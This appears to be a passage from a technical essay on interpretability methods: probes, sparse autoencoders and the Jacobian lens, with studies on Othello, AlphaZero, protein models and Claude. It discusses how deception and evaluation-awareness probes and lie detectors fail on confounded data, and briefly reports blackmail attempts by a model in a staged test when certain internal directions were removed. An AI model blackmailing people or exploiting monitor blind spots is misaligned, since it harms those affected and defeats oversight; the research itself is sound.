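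A failed probe may therefore mean that the researcher tried the wrong human concept. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions", though they note that "mine" and "yours" make sense in hindsight, since the rules are the same for both players. Alternative concepts are easy to test in Othello because there are few sensible ways to describe a disc and a short program can generate labels for each description, but nobody has a comparable list of alternatives for honesty.

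Even the right labels did not explain the whole network. From about the middle of the game, it often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the full board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suspect that simpler rules are enough when few squares are empty. The main result seems to hold more widely. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that the models learned very similar board features.

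### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a harder test, since it taught itself chess and became stronger than any person. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed its network for human concepts, defining a concept as any function that assigns a number to a chess position. They took some of these functions from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose programmers had written formulas for ideas such as king safety, and wrote another 116 themselves. The functions produced the labels, so no one had to annotate positions by hand.

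For each concept, the researchers trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, at each of 20 layers and at many points during AlphaZero's training. A penalty on large weights forced each probe to use only a small part of the activation. They scored numerical concepts by r², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average. As controls, they also trained probes on the raw board position, on an untrained network and with random labels.

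Many concepts became readable around 32,000 steps into AlphaZero's million training steps. The longer 2021 version of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* reports an r² above 0.75 for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, from the tenth layer and 64,000 steps onward. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. This is good evidence that human concepts can appear in a model trained without human data, although the rules of chess probably make some of them hard to avoid.

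In 12 of the most extreme errors, the probe rated White's position much higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. McGrath and colleagues' explanation is that Stockfish finishes calculating an exchange of pieces before it evaluates the position, while AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through, so its network has to look ahead a little. The network's evaluation is therefore close to Stockfish's except in the middle of an exchange.

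A few concepts, many of them about pawns, were nearly impossible to read at any layer, though the penalty on weights may be partly responsible. Accuracy on most concepts stopped rising after about the tenth layer, and on some, such as threats, it later fell. McGrath and colleagues conclude that their concepts describe only the earlier layers. When they broke the activations into components without using labels, most of the components in later layers had no explanation. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes a more recent search of those layers for concepts that people lack.

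### Concepts the researcher did not think of

A probe tests only for the concept in its labels. Researchers can try rival labels, treat a large gap between linear and non-linear probes as a warning, and study the probe's errors, but they still have to think of the alternative concepts themselves.

One human word may also cover several of the model's concepts. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the best single probe for deception improved AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The second figure is an optimistic estimate because they chose the probes after seeing the results. Their synthetic experiments suggest that someone who knows in advance which type of deception to expect could get most of the gain, but an overseer often won't know.

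### The nearby concept

If all the angry messages in the training data are in capital letters and the others are not, training a probe to detect anger produces the same probe as training it to detect capital letters. Testing on held-out messages from the same source won't reveal the problem. The researcher has to suspect capital letters before looking for messages that separate the two, such as angry messages in lowercase.

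A probe for evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested, may instead detect surface features of the prompt. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports a probe with an AUROC of 0.816. Classifiers that used only prompt length or the number of special characters scored below 0.6, which the paper took as evidence that the probe had found something meaningful. Those controls were sensible, but they did not test whether the probe was detecting the layout of benchmark questions.

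*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested the effect of layout directly, using probes on Llama 3.1 8B. The standard training data consisted of benchmark questions and ordinary chats. Devbunova added conversational test items, and chats that another model had rewritten in benchmark format. Paired training used all four kinds of prompt, so format no longer predicted the label. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation.

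| Training data | Benchmark questions | Conversational test items | Ordinary chats | Chats in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe was clearly tracking format. The paired probe may be tracking the prompts' sources rather than evaluation, because its test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts. The labels are also debatable, since a person who received a chat request rewritten as a multiple-choice question might reasonably think it was a test.

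A common remedy is to build the training data from matched pairs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts with the same task, style and length, which differed only in whether the wording suggested a test or real use. This removes layout as a clue, but because some of the prompts mention a test outright, the probe may have learned to detect mentions of tests. Probes also still transfer poorly between datasets. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compared ten probes across four benchmarks, and the best had a median AUROC of 0.661. Another probe scored 0.931 on one benchmark but had a median of 0.485, so testing on that benchmark alone would have greatly overstated its performance.

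Lie detectors have the same weakness. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on data in which the false answers, rather than the true ones, had a property that usually accompanies truth. In one set, the false answers followed a formatting instruction that the true answers broke. For example, when the model had to add 7 and 6 and answer in square brackets, the true answer was "(13)" and the false one was "[11]". In another set, the model was less likely to give the true answers than the false ones, and in the third, the true answers contradicted the beliefs of a character it was playing. Every probe failed at least one of the three tests.

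A new probe, whose training data included true answers that broke instructions, passed all three tests. This is encouraging, although its designers knew which confusions they would be testing for. Von Klinski and colleagues also define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says in its default role. If a lie were instead defined by the beliefs of the character the model is playing, some of these failures would count as successes.

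Researchers now more routinely test on data where the usual correlation fails. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) trains on data where an irrelevant cue predicts the label, then weakens, removes or reverses the correlation at test time. Reversal is especially informative because a probe that relies on the cue should do worse than guessing. But this test only rules out the cues that researchers thought to reverse.

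How much it matters if a probe tracks a nearby concept depends on the probe's purpose. A filter for harmful requests can be useful even if it partly tracks alarming vocabulary, provided its users know what errors this causes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that such probes flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. In those cases, the label "harmful request" would misdescribe the model's reasoning.

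### Information the model may not use

Even a probe for the right concept shows only that the information is present. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that a concept's broader category could often be read from Qwen3 14B's activations, but changing the relevant directions had little effect on the words the model predicted. Researchers therefore follow up with interventions, as in the Othello studies, to test whether the model uses the information.

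A probe can also mislead when it is used to check whether a concept has been removed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) removed the directions that seemed to encode which language a text was in. In some settings the original probe's accuracy fell almost to chance, but a new probe trained on the altered activations still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time. Anyone who claims to have removed a concept should therefore train a new probe afterwards. *Refit the Probe* (2026) also removes random directions along which the activations vary about as much, to check whether the model's performance would have dropped anyway.

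## Searching for concepts nobody has named

Researchers look for concepts without choosing them in advance by breaking activations down into recurring parts, then asking what each part means. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It learns the dictionary from the activations alone, without human labels. Someone then has to name the features using human concepts, and unfamiliar concepts are easiest to lose at this step.

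### Training the dictionary

A researcher runs a large body of text through the target model and saves the activations from one layer. The encoder, the first half of the autoencoder, turns each activation x into a list of feature strengths,

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),

where σ sets negative values to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. In the traditional version, training adjusts both halves to minimise the average of

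‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the sparsity term, is the total strength of the m features multiplied by λ. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, note that the autoencoder could reduce this term by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller, so researchers fix the length of every direction at 1.

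The earlier example of three colours 120 degrees apart in two dimensions, with red at (1, 0), shows what the sparsity term does. The activation (2, 0) can be described as red at strength 2, or as red at strength 3 plus green and blue at strength 1 each. Both descriptions are exact, so the error term is zero for both. The sparsity term is 2λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours the first. This assumes that few concepts are active at once, which the activations don't establish.

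The sparsity term also makes the autoencoder understate strengths. With λ at 0.2, the loss for this activation is lowest when red's strength is 1.9. Newer designs avoid this problem. A TopK autoencoder, for example, drops the sparsity term, keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 features for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google whose activations have 2,304 numbers. Training each dictionary took 500 million tokens of text and about 12 hours on a single GPU. For every token, a dictionary produces a short list of numbered features and their strengths, with about 160 features active at a time in the main comparisons.

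### From a feature to a label

Nobody can read 73,728 features by hand, so a language model usually labels them. Following a common procedure, Korznikov and colleagues randomly chose 200 features, collected up to 15 passages on which each was most active, and asked GPT-4o-mini for a concise description, such as "sentiment terms". For each feature, they also assembled 100 test passages, 50 that activated it at various strengths and 50 random ones that did not. A separate copy of GPT-4o-mini, given only the description and the test passages, guessed which ones activated the feature. The label's score is the share of passages classified correctly, so random guessing would score about 0.5. Labels for a fully trained dictionary averaged 0.90.

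Other scoring methods require more detailed judgments. In "fuzzing", the judge is given passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. In "simulation", the judge predicts how active the feature is at each token, which is more informative but takes a lot of compute.

A label can score 0.90 and still be wrong in important ways. The refund model's feature responds to angry messages and to polite notes about late birthday presents, but not to sarcasm. The strongest examples might all be angry, so the labeller writes "angry customer". Suppose the 50 activating test messages include 43 angry ones and 7 about presents, and one of the 50 others is a sarcastic complaint. A judge who applies the label perfectly gets 43 + 49 = 92 of the 100 messages right, so the wrong label scores 0.92. Sarcasm lowers the score by only 0.01, because a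 random sample contains so little of it. The test would need to include more angry messages that leave the feature inactive to expose the error.

### Fluent names for unfamiliar patterns

A labeller who has to produce a short phrase will produce one even if the pattern has no name. If the pattern overlaps well with a familiar concept, that concept's name gets a high score and hides the difference between the two. If it overlaps with nothing familiar, every short label scores badly, and the feature looks just like noise. A researcher who keeps only the well-labelled features will discard most of the unfamiliar ones. The score also measures whether one language model can use another's description, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a person would recognise the concept.

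Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, designed a test for this failure. They had built a library of 33,732 concepts by having a language model tag millions of documents, grouping similar tags, and having a model name each group. Their worry was that it had given fluent names to groups no person would recognise. For each concept they therefore listed "lifted words", the words w with the highest values of

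P(w | concept) / P(w),

which measures how much more common a word is in text with that concept than in text generally.

In the first phase, nine people saw only the word lists for 100 concepts. They wrote their own name for each list and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly it formed a recognisable concept. They judged 55% of the lists they saw to be recognisable, 27% borderline and 17% incoherent. In the second phase, eight people rated how well several names fitted the word list for each of 34 concepts, without knowing where the names came from.

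| Name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Written by the language model | 3.98 |
| Written by another person | 3.50 |
| Name of a concept with a similar embedding | 2.72 |
| Name of a neighbouring concept in the library's taxonomy | 2.08 |
| Deliberately generic filler | 1.62 |

The model's names did at least as well as human ones, which is good evidence that they were not arbitrary. But this was a favourable case, because the groups consisted of tags already written in ordinary language, and Madsen and colleagues had removed about 17,000 of the original 80,000 for incoherence. Features found inside a model haven't been filtered this way. The first phase is the part most worth copying for these features, because people see the evidence before any label and can say that they don't recognise a concept. If they saw a label such as "angry customer" first, they would probably find anger in the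 evidence.

### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

A good label may also describe the text better than it describes the model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The copies had no learned concepts to find.

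In the largest model, fuzzing scores for the random copies overlapped with those for the trained model. The random copies of the smallest model scored relatively low, so the test could distinguish them from the trained model to some extent. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, and scores fell to near chance.

The control result may arise because a random network still starts from the same list of numbers each time it reads "parcel", and later activations retain some trace of it. An autoencoder can find that trace, and the label "the word parcel" will then predict the feature's activations very well. The label is correct, but it describes a regularity in the input that remains after a series of random multiplications.

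Heap and colleagues found a difference that the scores had missed. For each feature they measured how widely its activity spread across different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is each token's share of the feature's total activity. (The choice of base 2 only sets the unit.) A feature active on "parcel" alone has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features there were more abstract. In the random copies it was mostly lower and did not rise in the same way. Heap and colleagues are careful to say that autoencoders may well find learned concepts in trained models, and that a high average label score just isn't evidence of it.

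Korznikov and colleagues ran the opposite control, with a real model and a partly random dictionary. In the mildest version, each feature's direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. Labels for these features scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for labels of features trained the ordinary way.

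This result is less damning than it sounds, because the constrained features still had plenty of room to learn. A direction with a component of 0.8 along its starting point can also have a component of 0.6 along any direction at right angles to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is large compared with the overlap of about 0.02 that is typical of two unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions. The encoder was also free to learn. When the researchers instead fixed the encoder's weights at random, chance largely determined which texts activated each feature, and only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Label scores can apparently detect when a dictionary is thoroughly random, but not when it is only partly random.

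### Features that split and absorb one another

In a larger dictionary, a broad feature often splits into narrower ones. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for features that track a word's first letter, which is easy to label correctly. They found one feature for lowercase "l" and another for capital "L", rather than a single feature for both. This kind of splitting is fairly harmless, because anyone who finds both features can combine them.

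Absorption is harder to notice. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words beginning with S but inactive on "short", though the model could spell that word. Feature 1085 was active on "short" and its variants instead. A probe had found a "starts with S" direction, and feature 1085's component along it was about a fifth as large as feature 6510's. But feature 1085 was about five times as strong on "short" as feature 6510 was on other S words, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S".

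Chanin and colleagues then removed feature 1085 and measured how strongly the model favoured S over other letters. Removing this feature had a far larger effect than removing any other. When they first took the "starts with S" component out of feature 1085, removing the rest had no significant effect. The model did use the fact that "short" starts with S, but the dictionary had included that information in feature 1085, its feature for the word "short".

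The sparsity term causes this. Suppose "short" and "starts with S" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and "short" never occurs without "starts with S". When both occur, a dictionary with a separate feature for each needs both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them needs a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training leads to the second, which leaves the general feature inactive. In a toy model with four known features, the autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one occurred only alongside a more common one, the dictionary's feature for the rarer one absorbed the common one's direction, as this arithmetic predicts. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in larger and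 sparser dictionaries.

This is a serious problem for an overseer using a feature as an alarm. If every message that threatens a lawsuit is angry, a "lawsuit threat" feature can absorb the anger, and the "angry customer" feature would then be inactive on some of the angriest messages. The label's score would barely reflect this, for the same reason that it barely reflected sarcasm. On the first-letter task, no feature performed as well as an ordinary probe, so a probe is probably the better choice when researchers already know which concept they want.

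### Dictionaries of different sizes

Dictionary size also affects which concepts a researcher finds. Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size, including one that was active on the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller dictionary mostly improved its reconstructions, so that dictionary had been missing some information entirely.

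Besides adding missing concepts, a larger dictionary can add features that combine concepts the model represents separately. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The larger dictionary's activations are sparser, and training may favour it even if the model treats colour and shape separately. A researcher would then find a "blue square" concept that the model may never use as a unit.

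Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. It approximated each direction as a sum of about four simpler ones. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a feature's parts and five candidate features, it picked the right one 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The sums accounted for only 55% of the variation among the directions.

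Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. That is reasonable advice for building a filter, but less satisfying for finding out which concepts the model has. Whether any decomposition is the right one is a separate problem.

### What the dictionary leaves out

No dictionary reproduces activations exactly. Leask and colleagues report how the gap shrinks with size for GPT-2 Small:

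| Features in dictionary | Active at once | Squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 1,536 | 40 | 2.22 | 94.2% |
| 12,288 | 44 | 1.46 | 97.1% |
| 98,304 | 44 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

Making the dictionary 128 times larger cut the error by 58%. The first doubling reduced it by 18% and the last by only 6%.

The final column makes the method look better than it is. Researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction, measure how much worse the model predicts text, and compare that with the damage from replacing the activation with zeros. Using zeros does so much damage that even 2% of that damage can be large. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a more informative comparison. When OpenAI researchers inserted the reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features into GPT-4, it predicted text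 about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. None of the 16 million features captures the difference between those two models, which most people would consider important.

Dictionaries seem to miss some kinds of structure systematically. Sharkey and colleagues describe work showing that a simple linear formula can predict much of the reconstruction error's direction and size from the original activation. Dictionaries may be missing concepts that take more than one direction to represent, such as the days of the week, which some models place on a circle. Researchers who trace how features influence one another often put the error in a separate "error node", which keeps the arithmetic exact but doesn't explain the error. Enlarging the dictionary indefinitely wouldn't help, because it would eventually have one feature for every activation.

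Korznikov and colleagues tested what autoencoders miss by generating artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. They gave each autoencoder a dictionary of exactly the right size. All four designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. Real activations may differ, since the artificial features occurred independently of one another, but Korznikov and colleagues expect realistic correlations to make the task harder.

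A concept can therefore matter to an overseer and still be too rare for the dictionary to include. The choice of training text also affects which concepts are included. Sharkey and colleagues report that dictionaries trained on general text mostly lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chats had them. Because of these gaps, a missing feature is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

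Madsen and colleagues avoid some of these problems by building the dictionary into the model. Their Steerling-8B has to express each prediction as a sum of contributions from named concepts, a much larger set of unnamed concepts, and a remainder. The sum is exact, but the unnamed concepts still need interpreting.

### Features that can be checked against nature

Protein and genome models offer a better way to test an unfamiliar feature. They learn from amino acid or DNA sequences, which people did not write and can't read fluently. But biologists can check a feature's proposed meaning against facts, such as whether a protein binds a molecule, rather than judging whether it sounds right.

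The first check compares a feature with a database of known structures. Suppose a feature is active on a similar stretch in each of 200 proteins, and the database lists a binding site at that stretch in 190 of them. The other ten may be model errors or database omissions. A second database built by other methods might settle some of these cases. For the rest, a laboratory can alter the stretch and see whether the protein stops binding.

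Databases of known patterns are quite likely to be incomplete, because cataloguing is slow. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database had only about 350 curated motifs (short patterns with a known function) as of 2025. A feature that matches nothing in such a database could still track something real.

One feature of the genome model Evo 2 has been independently tested in roughly this way. Evo 2's developers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model and found a feature, f/19746, associated with prophages, which are stretches of viral DNA embedded in a microbe's genome. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, tested the feature on its own set of genomes. The feature activated cleanly on the prophage regions in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or activated in unrelated regions.

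The benchmark scored detection by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance. The feature averaged 0.636, and a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations to detect prophages averaged 0.680. That is impressive for a feature found without labels, but it also shows that "prophage" only approximately describes what the feature detects. The failures on particular genomes show where the label is inaccurate, which a single score on random passages would not have shown.

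*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* looked for features that accompany a high melting temperature in nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Some of these features picked out parts already known to stabilise the molecule, such as disulfide bonds. Others picked out amino acids that nobody had previously identified as stabilising. These amino acids are still only candidates, because a correlation with melting temperature doesn't show that they raise it. A laboratory could test each one by replacing it and measuring the melting temperature again.

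Even here, experts had to work out by hand what each feature meant, and the study suggests using language models for this annotation instead. That would save a great deal of labour but bring back the risk of plausible but wrong labels. For a nanobody feature, a laboratory experiment can at least expose a wrong label. No comparable experiment exists for a feature labelled "angry customer", which can be tested only against more text and the model's own behaviour.

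## Reading single words out of internal states

A sparse autoencoder produces numbered features that someone then has to name. A lens needs no labels or dictionary because it turns an activation directly into a ranked list of words from the model's own vocabulary. The best recent version has produced some of the clearest evidence about which concepts a model uses in silent reasoning. But a lens can only output words, so it isn't clear what it would output for a concept that has no word.

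### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The simplest version, the logit lens, multiplies a middle-layer activation by the unembedding matrix, as if the remaining layers did not exist. This works to some extent because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so a direction that favours "Paris" at the end often does so a few layers earlier too. The readout becomes unreliable in earlier layers. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic give an example in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, using a prompt whose answer is "red" and whose unstated intermediate step is Mars. The logit lens produced "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers. Below layer 58, with the model's depth rescaled to run from 0 to 100, it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

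The tuned lens adds a linear correction for each layer, which researchers train to predict the model's final output. On the same prompt, it predicted the final answer, "red", from layer 38 onward, and this early guess crowded out Mars. In the earliest layers, its advantage over the logit lens came from adding the same constant whatever the activation, so it was effectively ignoring the activation.

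The Jacobian lens relies on cause and effect instead of prediction. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here, each entry gives the change in one number of the final-layer activation per unit of a very small change in one number of the earlier activation. Gurnee and colleagues include effects at the same position t and at every later position t′, then average over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

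J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all t, all t′ ≥ t, and all prompts.

This gives one square matrix for each layer ℓ, which researchers compute once per model. To read an activation h, they multiply it by that matrix, apply the rescaling that the model normally applies before unembedding, multiply by the unembedding matrix W_U, and convert the scores to probabilities:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)).

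The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ leaves h unchanged.

Averaging the Jacobian over many prompts keeps the words that an activation tends to make available across contexts, and mostly removes its effect on what the model is about to output in one particular context. Suppose that slightly strengthening a "spider" direction raises the score of the word "spider" by 1 in every prompt. In only one prompt, which asks how many legs the animal has, it also raises "8" by 3. The Jacobian from that prompt alone would rank "8" above "spider". Averaging over 1,000 prompts leaves "spider" at 1 and reduces "8" to 0.003.

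In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic invited, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) largely accept the paper's main findings. One of the commentators, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, explains that the tuned lens does worse because it brings in associations the model hasn't computed yet. If the model is thinking about basketball now, the tuned lens in effect predicts what it will be thinking about by the last layer. The Jacobian avoids this by measuring the effect of a change too small to set off that further processing.

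Averaging over only ten prompts was also enough for the method to beat both older lenses at finding known intermediate steps. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used for most of the experiments, the method's readouts make sense from about layer 38 to layer 92. Earlier readouts are mostly noise, and later ones just give the next token.

### Swapping one word for another

Some readouts closely resemble steps of reasoning. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting, "nine" appeared in the lens and then, at later layers, "seven". In Claude Opus 4.5, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in that order when the model was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7.

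To test whether the model uses these words, the researchers swap them. Each token has a lens vector, the direction in activation space that raises its score. The researchers find the combination of two lens vectors that best reproduces the activation, then exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Fitting both vectors together avoids one of the mistakes described earlier, where an activation that contained only France gave a reading of 1.8 for Italy because the two directions overlap. If France is (1, 0, 0) and Italy is (0.6, 0.8, 0), fitting both to the activation (3, 0, 2) gives 3 units of France and none of Italy, and the swap produces (1.8, 2.4, 2). Overlap with a third concept could still cause errors.

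For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts with randomly chosen replacements, the swap produced the matching new answer 70% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the numbers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If the "spider" vector contained a little of "8", so that swapping it changed the answer directly, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The earlier effect of the animal swap is therefore good evidence that the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

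A model can also use the same vector for several purposes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes swapping "France" for "China" in four different questions. The model's answers changed to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. Such swaps worked much less often for other subjects. Across sixteen kinds of question, they succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, including 42 of 48 about countries and none of 48 about number words.

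### The word-like part of a concept

These swaps don't show whether other parts of the model's representation of a concept would work just as well. To find out, Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors without the lens. In one experiment, they recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the resulting vector into a word-like part and a remainder. The word-like part is the closest match they could build by adding up a few lens vectors (16 in this experiment) with positive weights. They call the set of all such sums the J-space.

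The word-like part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance (its squared length). The table shows the results of swapping each part separately. In the naming task, the model thought of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then named it. A swap succeeded if the replacement was among the model's five most likely answers. In the reasoning task, the concept was an unstated intermediate step, like the spider, and the new answer had to be the model's most likely answer.

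| What the researchers swapped | Naming | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors alone | 88% | 60% |
| Word-like part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| The rest | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the word-like part held at its normal value | 0% | 6% |

The last row is a check on the third. Swapping the rest of the vector might lead later layers to recompute the concept in word-like form. Holding the relevant lens readings fixed prevents this, and doing so removed most of the remaining effect.

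The reasoning column is more informative. A lens vector is by definition a direction that makes the model more likely to say a word, so we would expect swapping lens vectors to change which word the model names. That definition did not guarantee that a swap would have an effect when the word is an intermediate step the model never says.

The naming column also needs a qualification, because the researchers scaled all the changes to the same size. A part with 6–7% of the variance is about a quarter as long as the whole vector, so this scaling made it roughly four times as strong relative to the rest as it normally is. The comparison shows that word-like directions are unusually effective, but not how much they contribute at their natural strength. Removing them tests that better.

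### What the model can do without it

For the removal tests, the researchers took out the ten strongest lens vectors at every position, over a band of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was already likely to produce next, in order to disrupt its reasoning rather than its output.

Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently. Even with the widest band removed, it did about as well as before at classifying sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and extracting answers from a passage. Its accuracy on two-step questions like the one about the spider fell to near zero. Its scores for summarizing, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets all fell well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Its scores on school mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

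A narrower experiment used passages in Spanish. After the researchers swapped the model's representation of "Spanish" for "French", the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked. Although the lens showed "Spanish" for every task, the model relied on that representation for only some of them.

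Sometimes the model uses a concept that doesn't appear in the lens. When asked to continue text with a fixed line width, it broke lines in roughly the right place, which requires tracking their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked for the length of a 46-character line, it answered 46, and numbers did appear. Swapping every number in the forties for one in the sixties changed that answer to 65, but the same swap did not change where the model broke lines.

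An overseer therefore can't treat a word's absence from the lens as evidence that the model isn't using the concept. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a harmful behaviour might become so well practised that it bypasses the word-like part in the same way. The words that do appear can still affect the model's behaviour. When they removed lens vectors such as "fake" and "fictional" in a staged scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone, blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs.

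### Two readings of a small number

The word-like part of a whole activation is also small. About 25 lens vectors are meaningfully active at once, and they never account for more than about 10% of the activation's variance beyond what random directions would. The lens therefore misses roughly nine-tenths or more of what the model represents at any point.

Much of that remainder is probably quite mundane. The researchers compared the lens with a sparse autoencoder's features and found that at most about 15% of them pointed clearly to a few words, once they had excluded features that just predict the next token. The others were mainly for bookkeeping. One tracked the first digit of a page range in an academic citation, and another tracked the variable in a loop that counts down. People can describe such features in a phrase, even though no single word names them. (The labels for these features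 came from automatic labelling, with the weaknesses described earlier.)

The results may mean that deliberate reasoning uses word-like content. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this is because a language model can only act by producing tokens, so keeping intermediate results in a form close to tokens is convenient. If so, models that also generate images might develop a visual counterpart. Nanda adds that many parts of the network have to use the same direction for a concept, and the direction that leads to outputting the word is a natural candidate because training keeps reinforcing it across different prompts.

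The other reading is that the lens finds word-like reasoning because it can find nothing else. In the same collection of commentaries, Patrick Butlin and colleagues at Eleos AI Research distinguish the J-space from the model's true working space, which the J-space may only partly match. The true space might have a single representation for "dog", "DOG" and "chien", which are separate tokens, and different representations for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on. Every swap on number words failed, which fits this reading if the model represents small numbers along directions that differ from the lens vectors for their names. But the swaps could also have failed because the model does this arithmetic outside the working space.

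The table is evidence against a simple version of the second reading. If the model reasoned about spiders through a wordless channel that the lens missed, swapping the rest of the concept vector should have changed the answer even with the word-like part held fixed, and it rarely did. But all the intermediate concepts in these tests, such as spiders and countries, had one-word names. The researchers had to choose such concepts because a swap requires a word to put in and a known answer to check. The experiments therefore support the first reading well for concepts that have a word, but provide very little evidence about concepts that don't. The near-total failure on two-step questions shows that the model needs the word-like part for those questions, but other questions might also depend on nameless concepts.

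### Readouts that nobody can interpret

Even in the layers where the lens works, some readouts make no sense to the researchers. Gurnee and colleagues say this is not typical, but they have not measured how often it happens. They suggest the cause could be noise from the averaging, concepts with no single-token name, or real content that the researchers failed to recognise.

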